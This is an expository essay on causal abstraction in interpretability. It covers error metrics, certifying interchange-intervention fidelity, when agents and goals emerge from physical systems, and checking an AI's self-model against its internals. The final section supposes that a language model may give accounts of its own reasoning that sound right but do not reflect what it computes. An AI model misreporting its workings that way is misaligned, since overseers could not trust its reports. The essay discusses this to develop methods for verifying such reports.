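For models that involve chance, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over the exogenous settings but still use the intervention with the largest average. Someone concerned only with serious errors can instead use the probability that the error is at least some size β. Beckers and colleagues also put a probability distribution over the many low-level ways to carry out one high-level intervention. In principle, a person could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. The distribution keeps such cases from dominating the score, much as the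 lottery does in a projected abstraction.

### Separating the approximation from the abstraction

Physicists often explain the ideal gas law in two steps. They assume that molecules collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace the molecules' average kinetic energy with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers and colleagues ask whether every approximate abstraction can be divided into these two kinds of step.

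If someone abstracts exactly and then changes the high-level model by at most α, the total error is at most α. If they change the low-level model by at most α and then abstract exactly, the error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the state map magnifies a difference between states. This factor can be large. For example, a map that turns voltages below 0.5 into 0 and the rest into 1 
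turns the difference of 0.02 between 0.49 and 0.51 into a difference of 1, so k is at least 50.

An approximate abstraction is not always an exact abstraction with a small error added afterwards. Suppose X2 copies X1 and X3 copies X2. The high-level model combines X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, and takes Y2 from X2. Changing X1 changes X2, so Y1 must affect Y2, but changing X2 changes X3, so Y2 must also affect Y1. No high-level model without a cycle can be exact here, so an approximate one can't be made by adding a small error to an exact one.

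A high-level model that is not an exact abstraction of the real system can still be an exact abstraction of a different low-level system. In this example, the high-level model has Y2 copy the X1 part of Y1 and has nothing affect Y1. It is exact for a system in which X3 copies the same outside influence as X1, rather than copying X2 as it does in the real system. Beckers and colleagues prove that such a substitute system always exists if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the substitute resembles the real system, and the substitute here lacks the causal link from X2 to X3.

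### Worst case, average and share of failures

Researchers disagree about how to combine the errors of many interventions into one number. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) uses the largest error over all interventions. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) uses an average that weights interventions equally, but lets the modeller give more weight to important ones. The Causal Abstraction Error is also an average, partly because *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* found averages easier to estimate by sampling. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only successes and failures, so it doesn't measure how large each failure is.

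The choice between these scores matters most when someone uses the model to make a decision. Suppose every predicted effect is within ε of the true one, and someone picks the option with the best predicted effect. That prediction may be too favorable by up to ε, and the prediction for the truly best option may be too unfavorable by up to ε, so the chosen option's true effect is at most 2ε worse than the best option's.

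An average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose there are 100 options, and 99 of them have a true effect of 10, which the model predicts correctly. For the last option, the model predicts 11 but the true effect is −89. The average error is only 1, yet a person who picks the option with the highest predicted effect ends up 99 worse off than with any other option. With 1,000 options and the same average error, the loss could be about ten times as large. Picking the highest prediction also tends to select options whose effects the model overestimates, so the error for the chosen option is usually larger than the average.

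A worst-case score has the opposite weakness, because a single unusual case can give an otherwise excellent model a bad score. The ideal gas law, for example, scores badly if the test includes states far from equilibrium, which nobody uses the law to describe. Leaving those states out is reasonable as long as the modeller says so.

### Errors that build up over several steps

Modellers often simplify in stages. Combining exact transformations introduces no error, but Rischel and Weichwald (2021) show in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* that the small errors of approximate transformations can combine into a large one.

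In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and all three variables run from 1 to 100. With both air conditioners at 100, the detailed model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1. A simpler model that ignores the second air conditioner gives 17%. A third model that ignores both gives 1.2% by their formulas, although they print 0.01%. The table compares two ways of measuring the error for this setting.

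| Simplification | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the second air conditioner | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Then ignore the first as well | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two errors | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Actual error of both steps together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

When error is measured with KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the total error across two steps can be more than double what would be expected. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps with arbitrarily small errors can produce an arbitrarily large total error. A modeller who checks each version only against the previous one could end up with a model far from the original without noticing.

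The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this. If a coin toss decides which of two models produces an observation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information the observation gives about which model produced it, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a simplification as the largest distance over all high-level interventions, and prove that the error of two successive simplifications is never more than the sum of their separate errors. Likewise, if experiments show that a detailed model is within a certain distance of the real system, simplifying the model adds at most the simplification's own error, and nobody has to repeat the experiments.

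They also object to the distances that Beckers and colleagues use, because these require a modeller to decide how much each newly invented high-level variable matters. They argue that someone who knows the task well enough to do that could judge the model directly by the actions it recommends. This is a fair point about a single, well-defined task, but the Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't measure how large an error is. If the true temperature is always 1, a model that always predicts 2 gets the same score as one that always predicts 100. The 2ε guarantee requires errors measured in the units of the decision, such as degrees or dollars, and the Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't provide these without further assumptions about the range of outcomes.

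### When conditions change

A model's error can also grow over time if the distribution of the exogenous variables changes. An exact transformation requires the high-level and low-level models to match for only one distribution of these variables, while a uniform transformation requires them to match for all distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) propose an intermediate requirement that the models match for every distribution in a chosen set.

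The set contains all the distributions that can result from shifting the observed values of the exogenous variables by a limited root-mean-square distance. The method looks for the linear state map whose error, averaged over interventions, is smallest under the worst distribution in the set. It alternates between finding the shift that produces the largest error and adjusting the map to reduce that error.

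Taken literally, the definition of an exact match is too strict. It lets the low-level and high-level distributions vary separately and requires every pair to match, but one low-level distribution can't match two different high-level ones. The learning method is still useful because it is only meant to make the largest mismatch small.

They also prove how wide the set must be to include the true distribution with a chosen probability. This width shrinks slowly as data accumulate. With six variables, halving it requires about 64 times as many samples.

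They used data with added noise to compare the robust maps with those from an otherwise similar method that assumes nothing will change. For measurements from battery manufacturing, the robust method reduced the error from 320 to 297, a small gain given that results varied by about 150 between runs. For coloured images of handwritten digits, it reduced the error from about 22,200 to 215, compared with 471 for the best competing method. The best of several widths gave an error of 48, but a user would not know in advance which width that was. When nothing changed, the ordinary method was slightly better in two simulations with linear rules, but the robust method was better in a simulation with nonlinear rules.

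### Failures that belong to particular inputs

A single score also doesn't show where the errors occur. Suppose that 5% of inputs always make a swap fail, whether they serve as the base or the source, and that the high-level model is exact for the other 95%. A random swap succeeds only if both inputs come from the 95%, so IIA is 0.95², or about 90%. A model that fails in one swap out of ten for every kind of input would have about the same score. In the first case, anyone who can recognise the 5% can rely on the high-level model for all other inputs, whereas in the second, excluding some kinds of input would not make the model more reliable.

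*Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026, proposes a method for telling these situations apart. The method connects two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions. It then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and trains a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to each group.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Small on a logic task with three yes-or-no conditions, P, Q and R, where the answer is "yes" if P and Q both hold or if R holds. They looked for a place in the model that stored the final answer and found one with an IIA of about 0.78. The method split the inputs into two groups by whether P and Q both held. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them.

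This pattern suggests that the place stores R rather than the answer. The two are the same unless P and Q both hold, in which case the answer is "yes" whatever R is, so changing R has no effect. A place that stored only R would score about 0.81 on random swaps, close to the observed figure. Repeating the procedure also separated P from Q, which recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that had included only the answer.

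The second experiment gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. The model behaved as predicted on only 24% of input pairs. The successful inputs mostly asked about the first three statements or the last one. For new inputs about those four statements, IIA was 90%, and it rose to 98% when a classifier chose the inputs using the model's internal features.

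In a third experiment, researchers looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. These high scores provide almost no evidence for the hypothesis, because copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a swap that had no effect would also score high. The researchers conclude that the place they found separates a few large groups of languages and doesn't represent language in general.

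A high score within a region supports the hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts that some swaps there will change the output. The region also needs testing on new inputs, because the method selects inputs that have already passed. The experiments mostly involved hypotheses with a single variable, and the researchers warn that large regions of success may be hard to find when several variables interact.

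### What a finite number of tests can rule out

Suppose n random tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than 5% once p is above about 3/n. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

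This calculation assumes that the tester chooses n beforehand. In practice, researchers often check the results during testing and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes a poor explanation more likely to score well by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) provides certificates that remain valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever the testing stops.

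The better of two versions treats the tests as a series of bets. For each possible failure rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the outcome of every test, at odds that are fair if that rate is the true one. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the tester can rule out a rate as soon as the gambler betting against it reaches $20. Asiaee limits the size of each bet, so a run without failures needs about 6/p tests to rule out a failure rate of p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 6,000 tests, twice as many as in a batch of fixed size. In the experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one that ignores how much the results vary.

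One experiment kept only 256 of the 512 units in the second hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. In both the full and the reduced network, the tests set some of the remaining units to the values they take on another image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

| How Asiaee chose the 256 units | Agreement, 10% of units swapped | Tests to certify at least 90% | Agreement, 50% of units swapped |
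|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose values varied most | 99% | 64 | 69% |
| At random | 95% | 249 | 52% |

No reduced network reached 90% agreement when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped. The same reduced network can therefore be excellent or poor depending on how strong the interventions are, so a certificate is useless unless it states their strength. The second row also shows that deleting half the units at random, which explains nothing about the network, can still produce a certificate of 90% agreement.

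A second experiment used the two-name task in GPT-2 Small. Asiaee ran the model on altered sentences and restored 13 attention heads to their values from the original sentences. On average, this recovered 97% of the model's preference for the correct name. Certifying an average of at least 90% took 102 tests, and certifying at least 95% took 357. Restoring only three heads was enough to certify 90%, after 110 tests. These percentages are averages, so the heads may not matter to the same degree in every sentence.

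The method also lets a tester focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, then corrects for the uneven sampling. This is a good way to find failures, but it roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify the best network, from 64 to 131. A researcher who tries 20 explanations and reports the best one needs stronger evidence, for example by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20.

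As Asiaee acknowledges, a certificate establishes the value of a score, not whether the score measures the right thing.

### When a less accurate model explains more

A model can fit a system perfectly while specifying almost nothing about how the system works, so fit alone doesn't settle which model the system implements. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and looked for where it combined them. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, they could find each number separately. By the end, they could find only the total. In between, models in which the network had already added two of the numbers were right for some swaps and wrong for others. The only hypothesis with a perfect score in every layer was that some part of the layer determines the total. That is true of any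 network that gives the right answer, so it doesn't explain how this one adds.

They describe this as a trade-off between a hypothesis's accuracy and its strength, which they measure by the number of inputs to which it assigns some internal structure. They address it by combining several models, each responsible for different inputs, and leaving some inputs unexplained. On this task and a logic task, the combinations explained more inputs than any single model at every level of accuracy.

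Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a simpler model can be the better explanation even if a more complicated one is more accurate. For example, the simple model of the network that compares two pairs, with its two comparisons, fails to predict the network's wrong answer on the input 200, 0, 1, 0. A more accurate model would include the rule that one gap must not be more than 199 times the other. Under that model, the network is working as it always does, so the answer counts as a mistake only by the standard of the simple model.

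The same applies to what internal states represent. Suppose a state usually means "these objects match" but sometimes occurs when they don't. If we always preferred the most accurate description, we would have to say the state means "these objects match, or they are in one of the exceptional cases", and it could never be wrong. Saying that a system misrepresents something therefore requires preferring a less accurate model.

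A strong point for the opposing view is that causal facts alone don't determine which deviations are mistakes. A researcher who may call any failed prediction a mistake can protect any hypothesis. The standard for mistakes has to come from somewhere else, such as what the designers intended, what the training rewarded, or what the system does successfully in most cases. We know what the hand-built network was meant to compute because somebody chose its weights, but for a trained network this is often part of what we want to find out.

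A reasonable compromise is to accept the simple model as an ideal if we can identify what causes its failures. In the hand-built network, every failure comes from the coefficient of 0.99, and we can say exactly which inputs it affects. When Llama gives the wrong month, the correct sum is often still present in an earlier layer, which is evidence that it added correctly and made the mistake afterwards. In both cases, experiments can check the claim that the system made a mistake. If the failures have nothing in common and we can't trace them to a particular step, the simpler explanation is that the system does something else.

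The more accurate model is still better for predicting what the system will do next, including its mistakes. We therefore have to choose between the two models only if we want one model to serve both purposes.

### How much error each use allows

No single tolerance suits every purpose, so a claim of faithfulness should name the purpose along with the size of the error.

For **prediction**, a small average error is enough if the test cases resemble the cases where people will use the model. A forecaster who uses the two-variable model of El Niño every year can accept an occasional bad forecast if most are good. But the forecaster needs to know the conditions under which the average error stays small, and should retest the model, or use a robust version, if the climate moves outside them. If the model fails on recognisable inputs, the forecaster can exclude those and trust the remaining predictions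 more.

A model used for control must be accurate for every option under consideration, including the unattractive ones, because the 2ε guarantee fails if even one option has a large error. The tests must also use the same interventions that the person will carry out, at the same strength. The reduced digit network would be a good guide to changing a tenth of its units but a bad guide to changing half. If the model results from several simplifications, the errors from all of them count towards ε.

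Average error matters little for safety claims, which are usually claims that some outcome will never, or almost never, happen. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result is reassuring only if future inputs arrive at random, as they did in the tests. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, and further training may make those inputs more common. In either case, the claim needs a limit on the error for every input and intervention in a stated set, which requires a proof or an exhaustive check. A deliberate search that finds no failures is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the quality of the search. The safety case must also cover behaviour that would count as mistakes under a simpler model.

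## Agents as high-level models of the physical systems they are made of

Beliefs and goals are high-level variables too. Someone who says that a cat is chasing a mouse is using a simple model of a system with billions of cells, and the model implies that the cat would turn if the mouse did. It also implies that the cat chooses its movements for their effects, although no single cell chooses anything. An account of when such models are faithful has to explain how parts without goals can form a system that has goals.

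### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a detailed model of all of it. No controller separates her from the world, and she is made of the same ordinary parts as everything around her.

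Most theories of rational choice describe agents that, like Alexei, are separate from their environment. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to make precise AIXI's commonly alleged failures as an embedded agent, and proved that they occur in a version of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

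Emmy can have trouble even choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose she knows her own workings so well that she is certain she will take the $10. To compare her options, she needs the probability of each outcome given that she takes the $5. Calculating it means dividing by the probability that she takes the $5, which is zero. A causal model avoids the division because it treats setting her choice to "$5" as an intervention, and it gives the effects of that intervention even if her decision rule never produces that choice. But the model must include her choice as a variable and still fit inside her head, so it has to leave out most of the detail. Demski and Garrabrant list using several models of one world, at different levels of description, as an open problem.

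John Wentworth thinks a theory of abstraction would solve most of these problems. He describes an embedded agent as a low-level system that abstracts into a goal-directed one and can operate in many environments requiring different behaviour. On this view, the world at its lowest level is one large causal model, and goals appear only in a model that leaves out most of the detail.

### Diagrams with and without an agent

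A causal diagram without an agent has only variables and arrows. In Wentworth's example, A is an investment between $0 and $1, B is the payout, and an arrow runs from A to B. To add an agent, he draws a cloud around A → B and an arrow from the cloud to A. The cloud stands for the model inside it, including the rule by which the payout depends on the investment. The new arrow means that the rule for A uses this model. The investor works out what each amount would pay and picks the best one. A depends on the rule for B, not on B's later value, so there is no ordinary causal loop. Wentworth takes the notation from an earlier post, *(A → B) → A*.

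Suppose that every dollar invested returns $2. The agent invests $1, but so would a machine that always invests $1, so we can't tell them apart by watching them. If the payout is instead fixed at $1 whatever the investment, the machine still invests $1, while the agent, if it knows about the change, invests nothing and still collects the payout. The causal diagrams for the agent and the machine differ only in what they predict when somebody changes the model.

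Wentworth (2020), in *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, asks how anyone could build the diagram with a cloud from pieces that have none. He answers that the cloud needs to exist only in the high-level model. Adding arrows to the low-level model never produces a cloud, but that model can be an ordinary one, provided that some interventions on its variables have the same results as changing a rule inside the cloud.

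His example is a detector for unusual measurements. Ten thermometers measure the temperature of a bath with tiny errors, and a light comes on if one reading is far from the rest. The light never comes on in ordinary use, but it does if the bath is at 40° and someone holds one reading at 90°. In the high-level model, the light responds to the diagram itself and comes on when an arrow from the bath to a thermometer is missing. The intervention map takes "hold this reading at 90°" to "remove this arrow".

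The match is only approximate, because holding a reading at 40° also removes the arrow but leaves the light off. The detector is also not a full agent, because its light has no effect on the bath or the thermometers, whereas an investor's choice affects the payout. Wentworth leaves open which ordinary models abstract into which models with agents, and which questions the simpler model can then be used to answer.

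### Maps and the processes that make them

People and equipment produce a street map of New York from the streets, and Wentworth includes this causal process in his account of what makes a map match a territory. The match also requires a class of queries for which answers from the map reliably predict those from the territory. People can use a street map to answer queries about distances and which streets connect, but it needn't be reliable for any others.

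Geiger and colleagues instead require the two levels to agree for every intervention in the domain of ω. Wentworth's queries include both interventions and ordinary predictions, such as the chance of rain when the sky is cloudy, and the answers need only be reliable. The modeller also chooses the domain of ω, which makes this difference smaller than it looks.

A more important difference is how the map is made. Someone could scribble lines that happened to match New York's streets, and people could use the drawing to answer every query correctly until the city closed a street. A company that regularly surveys the streets would then update its map, while the scribble would stay wrong. Knowing how a map was made therefore helps us judge whether to trust it after changes it hasn't been tested on.

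Wentworth notes that a thermostat is like a thermometer with map and territory exchanged, because the display setting determines the temperature of the room rather than the other way around. He conjectures informally, without a proof, that whenever the causal structure of a map follows from that of its territory, the match comes from some combination of merging variables and embedded processes like these.

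### What a thermostat wants and believes

An electronic thermostat might represent each degree Celsius as 0.1 volts. Its physical variables include the voltage from the dial, the voltage from the temperature sensor, a switch, the heater's output and the motion of the air molecules. The switch turns the heater on whenever the sensor's voltage is below the dial's. The agent model has a target, a believed temperature, an action and a room temperature. The state map multiplies the dial's voltage by ten to get the target and the sensor's voltage by ten to get the believed temperature.

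A room staying at 20° is weak evidence for the agent model, because in steady weather a heater on a timer could also keep it there. The interventions in the table are better tests.

| Physical intervention | Meaning in the agent model | Predicted behaviour | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the dial from 2.0 to 2.2 volts | Set the target to 22° | The room warms to about 22° | As predicted |
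| Warm only the sensor to 25° in a room at 17° | Set the believed temperature to 25° | The heater stays off | As predicted |
| Open a window | Make the room lose heat faster | The heater runs for longer | As predicted |
| Replace the heater with a cooler | Reverse the effect of the action | The device stops switching on in a cold room | It still switches on, and the room gets colder |

The thermostat passes the first two tests, which the timer would fail, so it has one part that acts as a target and another that acts as a belief about the temperature. The last row refutes the stronger claim that the thermostat turns on the heater because it expects this to warm the room. The thermostat has no model of what its action does, so the cloud doesn't belong in its diagram.

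The second test bears on a question from one of Wentworth's readers, who asked why his diagrams don't distinguish the actual model from the agent's beliefs about it. Wentworth replied that the two are the same for ideal agents in game theory and that he considers a mismatch a failure of the abstraction, though a diagram could easily separate them. For real systems this separation seems necessary, because a thermostat that misreads the room's temperature still behaves exactly as an agent with a false belief would.

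An even simpler model has a single arrow from the target to the room temperature. It holds only while the heater is strong enough to reach the target. If the heater can keep the room at most 25° warmer than the air outside, then when it is −10° outside, the room can't get above 15°, whatever the target is.

Some controllers settle short of their targets even when they have enough power to reach them. Suppose a heater's output depends on the gap between the target and the room temperature, and each degree of gap keeps the room 4° warmer than the outside air. With a target of 20° and an outside temperature of 0°, the room settles at 16°, where the 4° gap provides 16° of warming. If it is 10° outside, the room settles at 18°. A controller that also adds up past gaps can reach 20°, but it needs another variable to store the total. The kind of controller is therefore relevant to whether 20° is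 the system's own goal or only a label on its dial.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of agents on the kind of test in the last row of the table. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A finished thermostat isn't one either, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently to control a cooler instead of a heater. They count the process that trains a program by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the resulting program if its behaviour no longer changes.

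The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the cheese's placement so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

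To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a second variable, called its mechanism, that represents its rule. An arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's mechanism means that the mouse changes how it chooses when the cheese's rule changes. The same method separates goals from means. The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, but not if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means.

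We can interpret changing a mechanism as changing a rule in every one of many repeated trials, so that the mouse can learn from earlier trials. This suggests a way to complete Wentworth's construction. A detailed model has separate variables for each trial, a memory that connects the trials, and a fixed rule for learning. A high-level model of one typical trial omits the memory, so changing the cheese's rule appears to change the mouse's rule directly. This high-level model contains a full agent whose choice affects the outcome it is about, even though the detailed model has no clouds.

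Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that every agent always chooses optimally and that the experimenter can give any variable any rule, with the agent knowing about the change. The theorem therefore guarantees that the procedure finds ideal agents where they exist. One of the assumptions excludes anything else that adapts in the same way, so the theorem doesn't show that everything that adapts contains a goal or a model of the world.

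The results also depend on the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. When a human and a robot share a goal, it wrongly merges them into one agent.

### What robust choices reveal

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep choosing well when its environment changes. The agent learns what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. The changes include fixing a variable in the environment at some value, transforming its value, and choosing between such changes at random.

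They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost all environments its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its success. An observer who knows what counts as success can work out both the arrows and the probabilities. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of optimal, the observer can still recover an approximate model, although weak causal links may be missing. For small shortfalls, the errors in the probabilities grow at most in proportion to the shortfall.

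The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a woman wants to carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, and minds both mistakes equally. We make the sky cloudy and tell her that we will also prevent any rain with probability q. If she stops taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375, the chance of rain at that point must be one half. Let p be the chance of rain under a cloudy sky if we don't interfere with the rain. Then (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8. We can repeat this with a clear sky, forcing rain with some probability if she starts out without an umbrella. If the chance of rain under a clear sky is not 0.8, clouds affect rain.

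So the woman's choices contain a causal model of the weather, or are "informationally equivalent" to one, as Richens and Everitt put it. This doesn't show where the model is in her brain, or whether any group of neurons represents clouds. An enormous table that listed a good enough choice for every change would also satisfy the theorem. To show that an internal state represents part of the environment, an experimenter still has to change that state and check that the choices change accordingly. Richens and Everitt cite such an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike those in its training.

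The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in their environment, which is a strong requirement. It also covers only decisions that don't affect that environment, such as predictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the second restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, rather than cope with many different environments.

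### Where an agent ends

Wentworth pictures the universe as a giant circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it with a box drawn around it. The agent takes in information, computes, and outputs a decision. In the comments, Abram Demski objected that an agent is more like a flow through a fluid, because agents learn, change themselves and create successors. Demski also doubted that an agent-like structure could exist unless some learning process had produced it.

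Wentworth agreed that a complete theory must cover all this, but he wanted to understand single decisions first. He pointed out that people recognised that cats have goals long before they knew anything about evolution. Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either, so learning also needs explaining.

Wentworth's reply is a good defence of studying an agent over a short period. It doesn't solve the problem for constructive abstraction over longer periods, because constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable a fixed group of parts, and an agent may replace its parts or store a belief in a new place. Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on where its boundary is drawn, as the thermostat shows when its designers are included or left out. Anyone claiming that something is an agent should therefore state which parts it includes and over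 what period the claim applies.

### Agents everywhere

Readers also wondered whether the agent model excludes anything. Wentworth himself asked whether every variable that responds to a cloud might count as maximising some artificial goal. One commenter, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, thought that an agent is just something to which we ascribe beliefs and goals, so it should practically always have a goal to maximise. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of models in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. In their theorem, an outside observer ascribes to a system a model of its environment, and that model may be trivial.

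Little formal work treats agency as a causal abstraction. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that earlier research on causal abstraction focused on models without agents. They define a variable as an agent with a certain goal if its rule is always a rational response to the other variables' rules. Every variable meets this definition for a goal that values all outcomes equally, because any response is then rational. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to at least one change in the other rules.

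Jørgensen and colleagues apply causal abstraction to a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither part aims at a high reward, but the system as a whole seems to. They prove that a model with a single reward-seeking agent is an abstraction of the two-part model.

They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. Citizens' preferences changed, as they might after a tax, and a high-level model predicted the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the original pollution levels, this reduced the error by 95% under a voting system that charges people for their effect on others, and by 89% when the median vote won. When a random citizen decided for the whole country, the model's error was 9% larger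 than if it had always predicted the original levels. How well a group can be modeled as one agent therefore depends on how its members make decisions.

These examples combine small agents into larger ones, whereas Wentworth wants to start from parts that are not agents. For that case, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a high-level decision can't be a non-trivial agent if its parts follow rules that never respond to changes in other rules and the high-level model preserves every detail of the decision's inputs.

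The theorem seems to need another condition, because a lamp that copies a switch is a counterexample. The high-level model can omit the arrow from the switch to the lamp and instead have the lamp choose the rule "stay on" or "stay off", whichever suits the switch's rule. If the only permitted interventions on the lamp's rule force the lamp on or off, the two models always agree, and the lamp counts as a non-trivial agent whose goal is to match the switch. Requiring a high-level counterpart for the lamp's real rule, "copy the switch", would exclude this case.

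MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make a related criticism of *Discovering Agents*. The method in *Discovering Agents* does not define which variables are mechanisms, so a modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version with them.

Repeated trials can distinguish the lamp from the mouse. If someone flips the switch in only one trial, the lamp changes at once, although the high-level model without the arrow predicts that it won't. If someone moves the cheese in only one trial, a mouse that learns from earlier trials still goes to the usual side.

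## Whether an agent's model of itself can be checked against its substrate

People and language models often explain themselves. Someone who says "I took the umbrella because it looked like rain" is giving a small causal model of their own behaviour, in which a belief about the weather determines what they carry. If this self-model is true, the belief exists somewhere in their brain, and they would have left the umbrella at home if they had believed otherwise. A self-model is therefore a high-level model with the agent's substrate as the low-level system. It is unusual only because the system it describes also produced it, and may have learned to produce descriptions that merely sound right.

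### Three tests, and a circuit that passes two of them

A self-model passes the behaviour test if it predicts what the agent does, including on altered inputs. It passes the reading test if an experimenter can work out the value of each of its variables from the state of the substrate. It passes the intervention test if changing the parts of the substrate that correspond to those variables changes the agent's behaviour as the self-model predicts. A self-model that passes the intervention test for every permitted intervention also passes the other two, because leaving the agent alone is one of the interventions, and the experimenter needs a map from substrate states to the variables' values to know which parts to change.

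The circuit M*, in which D1 compares the first pair but nothing depends on D1, shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose the circuit has a printer that prints "I compare the first pair, then use the result". Read as a causal model, this sentence describes the two-comparison algorithm, in which B1 records whether the first pair matches.

| Test | What the printed report implies | What the circuit does |
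|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The right answer on all 16 inputs | Gives the right answer on all 16 |
| Reading | Some part of the circuit always equals B1 | D1 always equals B1 |
| Intervention | Reversing D1 reverses the answer | The answer stays the same |

There are 256 ways to copy D1 from one run into another. In half of them, the copied value differs from the original, so the circuit's answer should change if the report is accurate, but it never does. The report is right about the other 128 swaps only because they replace D1 with the same value.

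Whether a report is true and whether the state it describes caused it are separate questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a report grounded if it would have been different had the state been different. If a language model describes itself as a transformer only because it was trained to, the description is true but not grounded. M* can have the opposite fault. If somebody connects the printer to D1 so that it also prints "the first pair matches" whenever D1 is 1, reversing D1 changes the printout. That sentence is grounded in D1, but the claim that the circuit uses the comparison is still false.

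Experiments on introspection usually change an internal state and check whether the report changes. The intervention test checks whether the behaviour that the report is about changes. A self-model can pass one test and fail the other.

### How to carry out the check

1. Elicit the self-model. Ask the agent how it reaches its answers, using several wordings and a fresh conversation, so that it can't work out a reply by rereading what it did. Write the reply as variables and rules. A reply such as "I considered everything carefully" implies nothing about any intervention, so nobody can test it.
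2. Fix the map. Decide which part of the substrate corresponds to each variable, which kinds of map are allowed and what will count as success, using inputs that play no role in the final test.
3. Intervene. Carry out interchange interventions on the chosen part.
4. Compare the resulting behaviour with what the self-model predicts, and with the effect of an edit of the same size that carries no information about the variable.
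5. Test what the self-model leaves out. Change inputs and internal parts that it doesn't mention, and check that the behaviour stays the same.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes strict rules for fixing the map and choosing the control. An experimenter may choose a location because it encodes the variable well, but not because an intervention there turned out to work. Each method gets one analysis on the held-out inputs, because trying new methods until one succeeds is a search rather than a test. The control repeats the whole fitting procedure with the variable's labels scrambled, and an effect counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the control's. The control is needed because copying almost any foreign state into a network will change its output somewhat, whatever that state represents.

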